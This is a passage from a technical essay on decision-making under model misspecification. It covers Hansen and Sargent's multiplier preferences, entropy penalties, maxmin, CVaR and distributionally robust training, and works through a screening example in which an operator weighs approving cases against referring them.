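Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since ln(q_i / p_i) is now c_i/θ − ln Z, the penalty equals the expected cost under q minus θ ln Z. Subtracting the penalty from the expected cost leaves

V = θ × ln Z = θ × ln(expected value of exp(cost/θ))

where the expectation uses the reference distribution. No other distribution can do better for the opponent, because it would score θ ln Z minus θ times its own relative entropy from q, and relative entropy is never negative.

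The search over all distributions thus reduces to a single average over the reference distribution. This average gives the risk-sensitive formula with s = 1/θ, which ranks decisions by the expected exponential of cost instead of expected cost. Statisticians call the change from p to q exponential tilting, because it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost. Hansen and Sargent's 2023 paper reports another name for it, a statistical version of Murphy's law.

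In the screening example, approval carries a 0.1% reference probability of a loss of 500, so its score is θ × ln(1 + 0.001 × (exp(500/θ) − 1)).

| θ | Worst-case rate of danger | Expected cost at that rate | Penalty | Score for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.27% | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 250 | 0.73% | 3.67 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
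| 100 | 12.9% | 64.7 | 50.9 | 13.8 |

Referral scores 1 whatever θ is, because its loss is the same in both states and the opponent would incur a penalty for changing the probabilities without raising the expected loss. An operator with a θ of 500 therefore approves, and one with a θ of 250 refers. The decision switches at a θ of about 397.

As θ falls, the score rises slowly at first and then very fast. For large θ it is close to the expected cost plus the variance of the cost divided by 2θ. That approximation gives 0.75 when θ is 500, which is not far off, but 1.00 when θ is 250, which is too low. It falls short because a rare loss of 500 has a very skewed distribution, and the exponential depends on the skew as well as the variance. When θ is 100, the opponent raises the rate of danger to 13%, which nobody who has seen one dangerous case in 1,000 should take seriously.

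The score also gives a guarantee. Whatever distribution P turns out to be true,

expected cost under P ≤ V + θ × relative entropy of P from the reference distribution

If the true rate is 1%, the guarantee for approval is 7.9 when θ is 500 and 5.1 when θ is 250, while the actual expected cost is 5. With a low θ, the guarantee starts from a worse score but worsens more slowly as the reference distribution becomes less accurate. Hansen and Sargent's 2001 paper shows the same trade-off in Laurence Ball's model of monetary policy. Rules designed with a finite θ do worse than the standard rule if Ball's model is right, and better if it is wrong in the ways the opponent would choose.

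### A price or a limit

The opponent's power can be limited by a budget instead of a price. In this constraint form, the opponent may choose any distribution whose relative entropy from the reference is at most κ, and pays nothing within that radius. This is maxmin with an ambiguity set built around the reference distribution. The two forms are closely related, because the worst expected cost within the radius equals

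the minimum, over θ, of (θ × ln(expected value of exp(cost/θ)) + θκ)

The worst-case distribution is again an exponential tilt, but the user now supplies κ and solves for θ. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several games of this kind to one another and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule.

The constraint and penalty forms can have the same worst case and still lead to different decisions. With κ at about 0.001, the opponent in the constraint form raises the rate of danger to 0.27%, exactly as in the penalty form with θ at 500. The constraint form then scores approval at 1.36, so the operator refers. The penalty form subtracts 0.50 for the implausibility of that rate and gets 0.86, so the operator approves. Comparing the worst-case rate in the table with the break-even rate of 0.2% can therefore give the wrong decision under the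 penalty form, where the operator approves until the worst-case rate reaches 0.35%.

The size of the stakes also matters in the penalty form. An operator with a θ of 250 prefers referral, which scores 1, to approval, which scores 1.59. But if the same operator can approve a random third of cases and refer the rest, the mixture scores 0.90, which beats both. This assumes that the opponent can alter the rate of danger but not the random selection. With only a third of the loss at stake, the opponent gains less from each unit of relative entropy, so it distorts the probabilities less. Under maxmin the mixture would score between the two options. It isn't obvious which behaviour is more sensible, but a developer who rescales a cost table has to rescale θ too, whereas κ can stay the same.

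### Choosing θ by detection error

Hansen and Sargent wanted to keep θ from being a free parameter that could justify any amount of caution. They proposed that decision-makers should fear only alternatives that are hard to distinguish from the reference model using the data they have. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use this principle to decide how much misspecification a person in an economic model should worry about.

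The user first chooses a trial value of θ and finds the worst-case distribution it produces. A statistician then receives a data set as large as the real one, equally likely to come from the reference model or the worst case, and picks whichever model makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the chance that this choice is wrong. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different. The user adjusts θ until this probability reaches a level they consider reasonable.

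Hansen and Sargent used a sample of 147 observations for Ball's model. At one setting, corresponding to θ = 25, the detection error probability was still 0.25. They concluded that a central bank could reasonably want protection against errors of that size, since a statistician would often fail to notice them.

The same calculation works for the screening example. With θ at 500, the statistician must choose between a rate of 0.1% and one of 0.27%. Given 1,000 labelled cases, the statistician picks the higher rate if at least two are dangerous and the lower rate otherwise. This rule is wrong 26% of the time when the lower rate is true and 25% of the time when the higher one is, so the detection error probability is about a quarter. With θ at 250 it is only 0.04, so the operator who refers is guarding against a rate that the statistician would almost always have detected from the data.

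That seems to favour approval, but only narrowly. The decision switches at a θ of 397, where the detection error probability is 0.20. An operator who guards only against alternatives with a detection error probability of 0.25 or more approves, while one who sets the limit at 0.15 refers. Detection error probability puts θ on a scale that people can interpret, but they still have to choose the limit themselves.

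More data reduces the caution if the operator keeps the detection error at a quarter. With ten dangerous cases among 10,000, the detection error for a rate of 0.27% would fall to about 0.02. The operator would have to raise θ to about 1,300 to bring it back to a quarter. The worst-case rate would then be 0.15%, and approval would score 0.61.

Detection error does not measure distribution shift, though. Collecting more labels from the same hospital would raise θ and reassure the operator, regardless of the rate at other hospitals.

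### Variational preferences

Multiplier preferences and maxmin belong to one family. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini described it in 2006 and called it variational preferences. For costs, each member scores a decision by

V = the maximum, over distributions P, of (expected cost under P − c(P))

where c is a convex function that assigns every distribution a penalty and has a minimum of zero. A smaller c means more aversion to uncertainty, because the opponent can reach bad distributions more cheaply.

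| Rule | Penalty c(P) |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | Zero for the reference distribution, infinite for all others |
| Maxmin | Zero inside the ambiguity set, infinite outside it |
| Multiplier preferences | θ × relative entropy from the reference distribution |
| Constrained multiplier preferences | θ × relative entropy inside the ambiguity set, infinite outside it |

The family rests on a weaker version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. Under their axiom, diluting two acts with the same constant act never changes which is better. The operator with a θ of 250 violates this axiom by preferring referral to approval but preferring a mixture of one-third approval and two-thirds referral to referral alone. Weak certainty independence requires only that replacing the constant in two diluted acts does not reverse their ranking, provided that the degree of dilution stays the same.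 The operator satisfies this axiom because adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises every score by the same amount.

These axioms give no reason to prefer relative entropy to any other convex penalty. Strzalecki later showed that adding Savage's sure-thing principle leaves relative entropy as the only option. Hansen and Sargent's 2023 paper gives more practical reasons for choosing it, including the closed form and the link to statistical tests between models.

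Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, introduced the last rule in the table. They object that a relative-entropy penalty treats all departures from the model alike, although researchers often trust some features of the model more than others. Their example is an experiment run by two teams, only one of which the researcher trusts. In the screening example, suppose the operator has outside reasons to be sure that the rate of danger is at most 0.5%. Maxmin over rates up to that limit scores approval at 2.5. The multiplier rule with a θ of 250 goes past the limit to 0.73% and scores it at 1.59. The constrained rule with the same θ stops at 0.5% and scores it at 1.49. The constrained rule never gives a higher score than either of the rules it combines.

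### Doubt about the weights and doubt about every model

The operator in the earlier example gives a weight of 8/9 to a rate of 0.05% and a weight of 1/9 to a rate of 0.5%. These weights are a prior over two models. An entropy penalty can protect the operator against a mistake in the prior or in the models, and Hansen and Sargent (2023) argue that these are different kinds of protection.

If the operator doubts only the prior, the opponent can shift weight from one model to the other but can't alter the models themselves. The calculation first takes the expected cost under each model and then applies the exponential:

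V = θ × ln(8/9 × exp(0.25/θ) + 1/9 × exp(2.5/θ))

This is a special case of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model. The score can't exceed 2.5, the expected cost under the worse of the two models, however low θ is. If the operator instead doubts the models, the exponential applies to the actual costs of 0 and 500, and the opponent can choose rates that neither model contains.

The same θ therefore has very different effects in the two calculations. With θ at 500, doubt about the prior raises the score for one approval from 0.5 to 0.5005, and the operator would refer only if θ were below 0.9. Doubt about a single model with a rate of 0.1% leads the operator to refer at any θ below 397.

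Doubt about the prior matters much more for a policy than for a single case. If the operator must approve or refer 1,000 cases together, the expected total cost of approval is 250 under one model and 2,500 under the other. With θ still at 500, doubt about the prior now gives approval a score of 1,444, against 1,000 for referral. A wrong belief about the rate affects every case, so the opponent incurs one penalty for shifting the prior but raises the expected cost of all 1,000 cases. Doubt about a single model gives 858 for the batch, exactly 1,000 times the score for one case, because the opponent incurs a separate penalty for each case.

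Hansen and Sargent use the distinction to reinterpret the theory that their earlier work inspired. Maccheroni, Marinacci, Rustichini and Strzalecki all placed the penalty on probabilities over states of the world. Hansen and Sargent take a state to be the parameter that identifies the true model. Under that interpretation, the axioms capture doubt about the prior but not the fear of misspecification that originally motivated multiplier preferences.

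The objection depends on what counts as a state. Andrews and colleagues hold the parameter fixed and apply axioms of the same type to the distribution of the data, which yields a penalty for misspecification. This works only if the parameter still has a meaning when the model is wrong. Many parameters inside a statistical model have no meaning in that case, but the true average effect of a treatment and the rate of danger among future cases still do.

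Hansen and Sargent think the operator cannot avoid the distinction by spreading a prior over every conceivable model. When a fixed list of parameters cannot describe all the possible distributions, any prior gives zero probability to most of them, in a precise topological sense of "most". A penalty on departures from a model can cover alternatives that nobody has described or weighted.

### Axioms for fear of misspecification

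*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first axioms for a decision-maker who has a set of models and suspects that all of them are wrong. It calls these models "structured", because each has some substantive reason behind it, and all other distributions "unstructured". In its criterion, the opponent can choose any distribution but faces a penalty that depends on that distribution's distance from the nearest structured model. The unstructured distributions have no scientific content of their own, and the paper describes them as a protective belt around the structured models.

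With relative entropy as the distance, the criterion equals the highest multiplier score that any structured model produces. When θ is infinite, it reduces to ordinary maxmin over the structured models, which is why Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe maxmin as neutral towards misspecification. An operator who plans for the worse of two rates hedges between them but still assumes that one of them is right.

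Lanzani (2025, *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*) keeps the prior and takes a weighted average of the multiplier scores. For the two candidate rates, the criteria give the following scores for one approval, with θ = 500 where a criterion uses it.

| Rule | What it guards against | Score for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Entropy penalty on the prior | Wrong weights on the two models | 0.50 |
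| Lanzani's average | Errors in both models | 0.86 |
| Maxmin over the two models | Not knowing which model is right | 2.50 |
| Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' criterion | Not knowing which is right, and errors in both | 4.28 |

Only the last two lead to referral. Maselli (2025), in *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, places the last rule and Lanzani's at opposite ends of a larger family. Decision makers who use either rule are averse to misspecification, but those who use the last rule are also extremely averse to ambiguity about which model fits best, while those who use Lanzani's are neutral about it. Maselli's axioms allow the two attitudes to vary independently, so one person can be more averse to misspecification than another without being more averse to ambiguity.

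Maselli also gives an example in which ambiguity aversion alone offers poor protection. A monopolist sets a price to maximise the profit it can guarantee over a set of possible distributions of what buyers would pay. Earlier work by Ball and Kattwinkel found that this guaranteed profit can drop to zero if the set is wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. Maselli shows that some concern for misspecification prevents this sudden drop. A developer who defines an ambiguity set and optimises hard against its worst member faces a similar risk if the true distribution lies slightly outside the set.

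Lanzani mainly asks how θ should change with experience. Anderson and colleagues assumed that people accept misspecification as permanent, because the data needed to rule out the alternatives would arrive too slowly to be worth waiting for. Lanzani instead lets concern about misspecification fade when the models explain past observations well and grow when they don't. The long-run result depends on how strictly people judge the fit. If every model is wrong, lenient people come to behave like maximisers of expected utility, and overly demanding people come to follow maxmin. Those who use a likelihood-ratio test properly stay moderately concerned, and any behaviour they settle into is robust control with θ determined by the fit.

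Lanzani defends this last group on normative grounds. Only this group does at least as well in the long run as the safest option guarantees, even when its models are wrong, and also has no regret when one of the models is right. Neither expected utility nor multiplier preferences with a constant θ meets both requirements. For the screening operator, this suggests looking at how the dangerous cases are distributed across batches as well as how many there are. If successive batches of 1,000 contained one, none, nine and one, no single rate would explain the record well. The operator would then have a reason to lower θ that a detection error based on sample size would not provide.

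### When the robust decision is the ordinary one

A pessimistic criterion sometimes produces the same decision as an ordinary one. Hansen and Sargent's 2023 paper gives an example in which a forecaster's loss is the square of the forecast error and the reference model is a normal distribution. An ordinary forecaster and one with multiplier preferences both predict the distribution's mean, given the available information.

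Tilting multiplies the density at each point by exp(error²/θ). If the forecast is the mean, the tilted distribution is still normal with the same mean, but its variance rises from σ² to σ²/(1 − 2σ²/θ). With a variance of 1 and a θ of 4, the variance doubles. The opponent makes large errors more likely in both directions equally, and moving the forecast either way would only help the opponent. If θ is 2σ² or lower, the score is infinite for every forecast, so the criterion cannot rank them.

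Andrews and colleagues prove a related result for estimation. When researchers minimise squared error and place no constraints on how the model might be wrong, the maximum likelihood estimator remains optimal in large samples. If they trust certain features of the data more than others, it can stop being optimal, in which case the best estimator uses those features to adjust the maximum likelihood estimate.

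Distrust of a model can change its forecasts if they feed into further decisions. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, study control problems with squared costs and linear dynamics, where a planner can first solve the problem as if the future were known and then insert forecasts. A planner who distrusts the model keeps the first step the same but changes the forecasts. Pessimism can affect the choice of action when one option, such as referral, is less exposed to the model's errors than another. A symmetric prediction problem may have no such option, and the developer would then pay for robust training and get the same predictions.

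### The comparison with PAC-Bayesian learning

Machine learning already has a well-known method that combines average loss with a relative-entropy penalty. PAC-Bayesian learning (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") produces a probability distribution over models in place of a single fitted model. As Hansen and Sargent's 2023 paper presents it, the learner starts from a baseline distribution over models and chooses a new distribution π to minimise

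average training loss under π + ξ × relative entropy of π from the baseline

The solution is another exponential tilt, which multiplies each model's baseline weight by exp(−training loss/ξ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. When ξ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the model with the lowest training loss, as in empirical risk minimisation. When ξ is very large, the weights stay close to the baseline. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and ξ is 1, the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Some statisticians recommend setting ξ above 1 to protect against a wrong model, an approach called "safe Bayesian" learning.

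The resemblance to multiplier preferences is mostly algebraic. In PAC-Bayesian learning, the learner chooses the tilted distribution to make the loss small, and the penalty stops the learner from trusting the training data too much. In the multiplier criterion, an opponent chooses the tilted distribution to make the cost large, and the penalty stops the opponent from moving too far from the baseline model. Hansen and Sargent point out that the PAC-Bayesian problem has no counterpart to the step that represents aversion to uncertainty in their framework. The PAC-Bayesian problem also has a different aim, to approximate the model with the lowest loss over the whole population.

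In the screening example, suppose one model approves everything, with an average training cost of 0.5, and another refers everything, at a cost of 1. With equal baseline weights and ξ set to 0.5, the PAC-Bayesian solution puts 73% of the weight on approval and 27% on referral. Raising ξ moves the weights back towards an even split but never beyond it, so the learner will favour referral only if the baseline already does. An operator with multiplier preferences doesn't need a baseline that favours referral, because lowering θ is enough to make referral the better choice.

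## When distrust of probabilities equals a change of costs

Lowering θ from 500 to 250 makes the screening operator refer cases instead of approving them. Raising the cost of a missed danger from 500 to 1,600 would have the same effect, even if the operator had no doubt about the rate. For many pessimistic objectives, ordinary training with different costs would produce the same model. A developer whose costs are already right therefore needs to know whether the pessimism represents distrust of the probabilities or a change of costs.

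### Worst-case weights on the training examples

Empirical risk minimisation gives each of the n labelled examples a weight of 1/n. Distributionally robust optimisation, applied to training, lets an opponent choose the weights after seeing the model's losses:

minimise over models: the maximum, over permitted weights w, of (w₁ × loss on example 1 + … + wₙ × loss on example n)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If only equal weights are permitted, this is empirical risk minimisation. If every set of weights is permitted, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst example, and the developer minimises the largest single loss in the data. Useful versions lie in between and differ in how far the weights may move from 1/n.

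### Averaging the worst third of losses

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, which make up a share the developer chooses. A developer who chooses one third sorts the cases by loss, ignores the better two thirds and averages the rest. CVaR came from finance, where people use it to express dislike of large losses whose probabilities may be well known.

An opponent who can at most triple the probability of any case produces the same number. Take 3,000 equally likely cases. The opponent can raise each probability from 1/3,000 to at most 1/1,000, so the total must be spread over at least 1,000 cases. If any probability is on a case outside the worst 1,000, then at least one of the worst 1,000 is below its limit, and moving some of that probability there can't lower the expected loss. The opponent therefore does best by raising each of the worst 1,000 cases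 to its limit, which makes the expected loss equal to their average loss.

For any other share a, the limit is 1/a times the original probability. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) states this form of CVaR for general distributions, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses it for a finite data set.

In the screening example, approval costs 500 in the 0.1% of cases that are dangerous and nothing in the others. The dangerous cases all fall in the worst third and make up 0.3% of it, so approval costs 1.5 on average there. Tripling the rate of danger across all cases gives the same average. Referral always costs 1, so a developer who minimises the average cost over the worst third refers. Over the worst half, both options cost 1 on average.

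Developers don't have to sort the losses at each step of training. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum, over thresholds t, of (t + (1/a) × the expected amount by which the loss exceeds t)

Losses below t count as zero excess. For approval, the best t is 0, which gives 0 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A developer can adjust t together with the model's parameters.

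*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) interprets CVaR as the expected loss of the worst-served subpopulation that makes up at least a share a of the whole. A developer might therefore use it to protect a minority that nobody has identified in the data, or to prepare for a future in which everyone the model is used on belongs to that minority. A bank can use the same formula for a portfolio with known odds without having either concern.

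A developer can also use a weighted sum of the plain expectation and CVaR. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that this sum is again a worst case, with a lower as well as an upper limit on each probability. Half the ordinary average plus half the average of the worst third lets the opponent multiply each probability by anything from 0.5 to 2. In the screening example, this doubles the assumed rate of danger, and approval and referral tie.

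### Coherent and convex risk measures

CVaR is one member of a class that has an exact description. A risk measure assigns a number to each uncertain loss. It is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A loss that is at least as large as another in every state gets at least as high a number.
- Adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the number.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive factor multiplies the number by that factor.
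- The number for the sum of two losses is no higher than the sum of their separate numbers.

Any worst-case expectation over a set of distributions meets these conditions. Ordinary expectations meet the first three, and taking a maximum preserves them. The fourth holds because the sum is evaluated under a single worst-case distribution, while each separate loss can have its own. Kuhn and colleagues credit Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) and Delbaen (2002) with proving the converse, that every coherent risk measure meeting a technical continuity condition is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

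Some popular criteria fall outside the class. Value-at-risk, the smallest threshold that losses exceed in no more than a chosen share of cases, fails the fourth condition. Suppose two independent gambles each have a 20% chance of losing 500, and the chosen share is one third. Each gamble alone has a value-at-risk of 0, but the chance of at least one loss is 36%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of 500. The mean cost plus the standard deviation fails the first condition. A gamble that costs 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing scores 1.2, while a certain cost of 1 scores 1, even though the gamble never costs more.

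Convex risk measures keep the first two conditions and replace the others with a weaker one, that the risk of a weighted average of two losses is no higher than the same weighted average of their risks. Under similar continuity conditions, each has the same form as variational preferences, namely the maximum over all distributions of the expected loss minus a penalty that depends on the distribution. The multiplier criterion is convex but not coherent. At a θ of 500, doubling every cost in the table raises the score for approval from 0.86 to 3.18, whereas a coherent measure would only double it.

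### From the multiplier criterion to a new cost table

With multiplier preferences, the change of costs is simple enough to write down. The criterion scores each model by

V = θ × ln(expected value of exp(cost/θ))

where the expectation uses the reference distribution. Since θ is positive and the logarithm always increases, the model with the lowest V is also the one with the lowest expected value of exp(cost/θ). Subtracting 1 from every model's score leaves their order unchanged. The developer is therefore minimising

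the expected value of (exp(cost/θ) − 1)

which is an ordinary expected cost, calculated from a table in which exp(c/θ) − 1 replaces each cost c. Correct decisions that cost nothing still cost nothing. Multiplying the whole table by a constant doesn't affect the choice either, so we can rescale it to give the cheapest error a cost of 1 again. The table below adds an error of intermediate cost for comparison.

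| Original cost | New cost, θ = 500 | New cost, θ = 250 | New cost, θ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 55.2 | 64.5 |
| 500 | 858 | 1,594 | 14,668 |

The break-even rate for approval is 1 divided by the new cost of a missed danger. It falls from 0.2% to about 0.117% when θ is 500, and to 0.063% when θ is 250. The estimated rate is 0.1%, so the operator approves when θ is 500 and refers when θ is 250. These are the same decisions as under the multiplier scores.

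An operator could reach the same decisions by adjusting the rate instead. Only the product of rate and cost matters here, so a cost of 858 at a rate of 0.1% has the same effect as a cost of 500 at a rate of 0.17%. The 0.17% rate is lower than the opponent's worst-case rate of 0.27% because the multiplier criterion subtracts a penalty for implausibility.

The costs of moderate errors hardly change, while the largest costs grow very quickly. If the table also contained a catastrophe with a cost of 5,000, a θ of 250 would raise that cost to about 120 billion, and a single such example in the training data would outweigh everything else. A value of θ that looks reasonable for one list of errors can therefore be absurd for a longer one.

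The derivation holds only if θ is fixed and the opponent distorts the probabilities of individual cases. It fails for the operator who doubts only the weights on two candidate rates, 0.05% and 0.5%, and must decide about 1,000 cases together. With θ at 500, that operator scores approval at 1,444 and referral at 1,000, so the operator refers. If the rate were known to be 0.1%, approval would score 500 and the operator would approve. The average rate is 0.1% in both situations, so no table of costs per case can produce both decisions.

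### When the opponent has a budget

If the opponent's relative entropy is capped at κ instead of penalised, each model's score is the minimum over θ of its multiplier score plus θκ. This θ is chosen separately for each model, so, unlike in ordinary training, each model in effect has its own cost table.

At the solution, though, the equivalence holds again. Choosing the best model and finding its θ is a single joint minimisation, so no other model can score lower at that same θ. With θ fixed, the term θκ is the same for every model and drops out, leaving the multiplier criterion. Ordinary training with the corresponding cost table would therefore choose the same model, but the developer can't write that table down before solving the problem.

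Suppose experts miss one dangerous case in ten, so a referred case has a 0.01% chance of costing 501. With κ at about 0.001, approval scores 1.36 at a θ of 500 and referral scores 1.41 at a θ of about 238, so the operator approves. The cost table for approval's θ reproduces this decision, but the table for referral's θ favours referral.

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* shows the same thing for a consumer. Its indifference curves join consumption plans that the consumer finds equally good. When θ and the budget are matched at a particular plan, the curves for the price and budget versions touch there but separate at most other plans, because the θ implied by a fixed budget varies from plan to plan. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) gives the formula for a family of distances, which requires finding two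 numbers for each loss. The threshold t in CVaR is such a number.

### Which choices can reveal the difference

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, worked out when distrust of probabilities can be told apart from a change of costs, even if both lead to the same model.

Strzalecki considers options that assign a lottery with known probabilities to each state of the world. Some simply assign a definite outcome to each state. No set of choices among these simpler options can distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility with a more curved utility function. A deterministic classifier is such an option, since the case being classified determines whether there is an error and what the error costs. So we can't tell from a developer's choice between such classifiers whether the developer distrusts the data or has raised the costs.

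Lotteries with known probabilities do separate distrust of probabilities from a change of costs. Someone with multiplier preferences uses ordinary expected utility when the probabilities are known and applies the extra curvature only when they are not. Suppose a random device gave an operator exactly a 0.1% chance of losing 500. An operator with a θ of 250 would not pay 1 to avoid that chance, since its expected cost is only 0.5. The same operator pays 1 to avoid an approval with an estimated 0.1% chance of danger. This difference in how the operator treats known and estimated probabilities is Ellsberg's pattern. An operator who had instead raised the cost of the loss to 1,594 would pay in both situations.

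The second source of uncertainty doesn't need to have known probabilities. Strzalecki also proves a version with two uncertain sources, one of which the person distrusts more than the other. For example, the operator might trust the estimated rate at which experts make mistakes but distrust the estimated rate of danger.

The theorem also explains why relative entropy has a fixed cost table and other penalties don't. Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences are the only variational preferences that can be rewritten as expected utility with an altered utility function. Under variational preferences, adding the same cost to every outcome can't change which option is better, and only linear and exponential functions preserve rankings when a constant is added.

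Squaring the costs can reverse a preference when the same fee is added to both options. An operator who squares them prefers a certain cost of 1 to a 30% chance of a cost of 2, because 1 is less than 0.3 × 4. If both options also carry a fee of 10, the certain cost scores 121 and the gamble scores 113.2, so the operator prefers the gamble. A developer who uses another penalty can still find a cost table that is equivalent at the solution, but no single table will reproduce the full ranking of models.

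### Classifiers whose errors all cost the same

If every error has the same cost, there is no ratio between costs for pessimism to change. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a result for this case, with an opponent who can choose any weights within a fixed f-divergence of the training distribution. An f-divergence, such as relative entropy, averages a convex function f of the ratio between new and old probabilities.

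When every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, the opponent gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others. Averaging the weights over all the errors leaves their total weight unchanged and, because f is convex, can't increase the divergence. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate. Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate until the worst case reaches 100%. Below that point, DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate.

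CVaR, the average loss over the worst share *a* of cases, follows the same pattern. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that for a deterministic classifier, it equals the error rate divided by *a*, up to a maximum of 1. When *a* is one third, error rates of 5% and 10% become 15% and 30%, and any error rate above one third becomes 100%.

Randomising between classifiers can reduce the average loss on the worst cases without changing the error rate. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify a different 10% of cases. Choosing between them with equal probability for each case still gives an error rate of 10%, but no case has more than a 50% chance of an error. The average loss over the worst tenth of cases therefore falls from 1 to 0.5. As in Strzalecki's theorem, a source of known probabilities produces a difference that doesn't appear among deterministic choices.

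Developers rarely minimise the error count directly, because small changes in a model's parameters usually leave the count unchanged. They train on a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. For such losses, Hu and colleagues prove that every stationary point of DRO (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training on a steeper loss.

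The proof builds the steeper loss from the opponent's weights. At the stationary point, these weights depend only on the size of each example's loss, and a larger loss never gets a smaller weight. The slope of the steeper loss is the slope of the original loss multiplied by this weight. With relative entropy, the weight is proportional to exp(loss/θ), so integrating the slope gives a multiple of exp(loss/θ) − 1, the same expression that transformed the cost table.

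Hu and colleagues concluded that this kind of DRO doesn't make classifiers robust to a changed distribution. A steeper loss makes training concentrate on the worst-fitted examples, which may be outliers or mislabelled. In their main experiment, linear classifiers trained with DRO had a higher average test error than ordinary ones on all eight data sets, though only slightly higher on the census-income data (15.4% against 15.3%).

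Unequal costs escape the ranking result. The proof relies on all errors having the same loss, and an opponent who can choose between a missed danger and a needless referral will put more weight on the missed danger. Consider two imaginary screening models:

| | Cases referred | Dangerous cases approved | Cost per case, original table | Cost per case, θ = 500 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.03% | 0.250 | 0.357 |
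| Model B | 20% | 0.015% | 0.275 | 0.329 |

Model A ranks above model B under ordinary training but below it under the multiplier criterion. Any cost ratio above 667 to 1 would also reverse the original ranking, and a θ of 500 raises the ratio to 858 to 1.

The result about steeper losses still applies, however. Like a change in the cost table, this kind of pessimism changes how the developer trades one type of error against another, but it takes no account of where the errors occur. Suppose one model misses 0.03% of cases at each of two equally large hospitals, while a second misses none at one hospital and 0.06% at the other. If both models refer the same number of cases, they score equally well under CVaR, relative-entropy DRO and every cost table, although the second would do much worse if most future cases came from the hospital where it misses 0.06%.

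Hu and colleagues propose an opponent who can change the weights of whole groups but not the mix of cases within them. This opponent responds to each group's average loss, so the first model beats the second. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on newsgroup posts divided into subcategories. The table shows the average test error and the error under the worst permitted change in the mix of subcategories.

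| Training method | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.0% | 35.6% |
| DRO over individual examples | 20.6% | 37.8% |
| DRO over subcategories | 23.3% | 31.1% |

DRO over subcategories achieved something that a uniform change of error costs isn't designed to achieve, but it raised ordinary error by 4.3 percentage points. Someone also has to specify which groups the opponent can reweight. If the groups are just the two classes, "safe" and "dangerous", reweighting them again amounts to changing the costs of the two kinds of error.

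### Costs that already include caution

The equivalence creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a missed danger does harm worth 300, but the people who set the cost table wrote 500 because they suspected that dangerous cases were more common than recorded. A developer who receives the table and shares their suspicion then trains with a θ of 500.

| | Effective cost of a missed danger |
|---|---|
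| Harm alone | 300 |
| Harm with a safety margin in the table | 500 |
| Harm of 300, trained with θ = 500 | 411 |
| Both the margin and θ = 500 | 858 |

Either precaution alone might have been reasonable, but together they nearly triple the cost of a missed danger. The increase is larger than the sum of the two adjustments because the exponential also enlarges the safety margin. The problem would not be visible in either the table or the training code.

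Some caution in a cost table is separate from pessimism about probabilities. The committee might have raised 300 to 500 because a single disaster would bankrupt the operator, which would also be true if the rate were known. A developer who then adds pessimism about the rate is responding to a different problem, but the entry alone doesn't show this, because distrust of the rate could also have produced 500.

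Strzalecki proposes measuring the two attitudes with two questions, and the method carries over to cost tables. The developer first asks what certain cost would be as bad as a known 0.1% chance of the loss, then asks the same question when 0.1% is only an estimate from the data. Answers of 0.5 and 1.59 would mean the entry of 500 is right and doubt about the rate corresponds to a θ of about 250. An answer of 1.59 to both would mean the entry should be about 1,590 and the respondent sees no reason for further pessimism. People may find it hard to give consistent answers about such small chances, but the first question at least makes them consider the cost separately from their doubt about the rate.

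### Does the caution fade with evidence?

Macroeconomists had to choose between the two readings when they tried to explain share prices. Shares have historically earned much more than safe assets, and Thomas Tallarini (2000) could account for this only by assuming that investors were extremely averse to risk. One version of his model needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50, according to QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*. With that coefficient, a person would give up nearly 9% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found risk aversion this strong in people's insurance, investments or wages.

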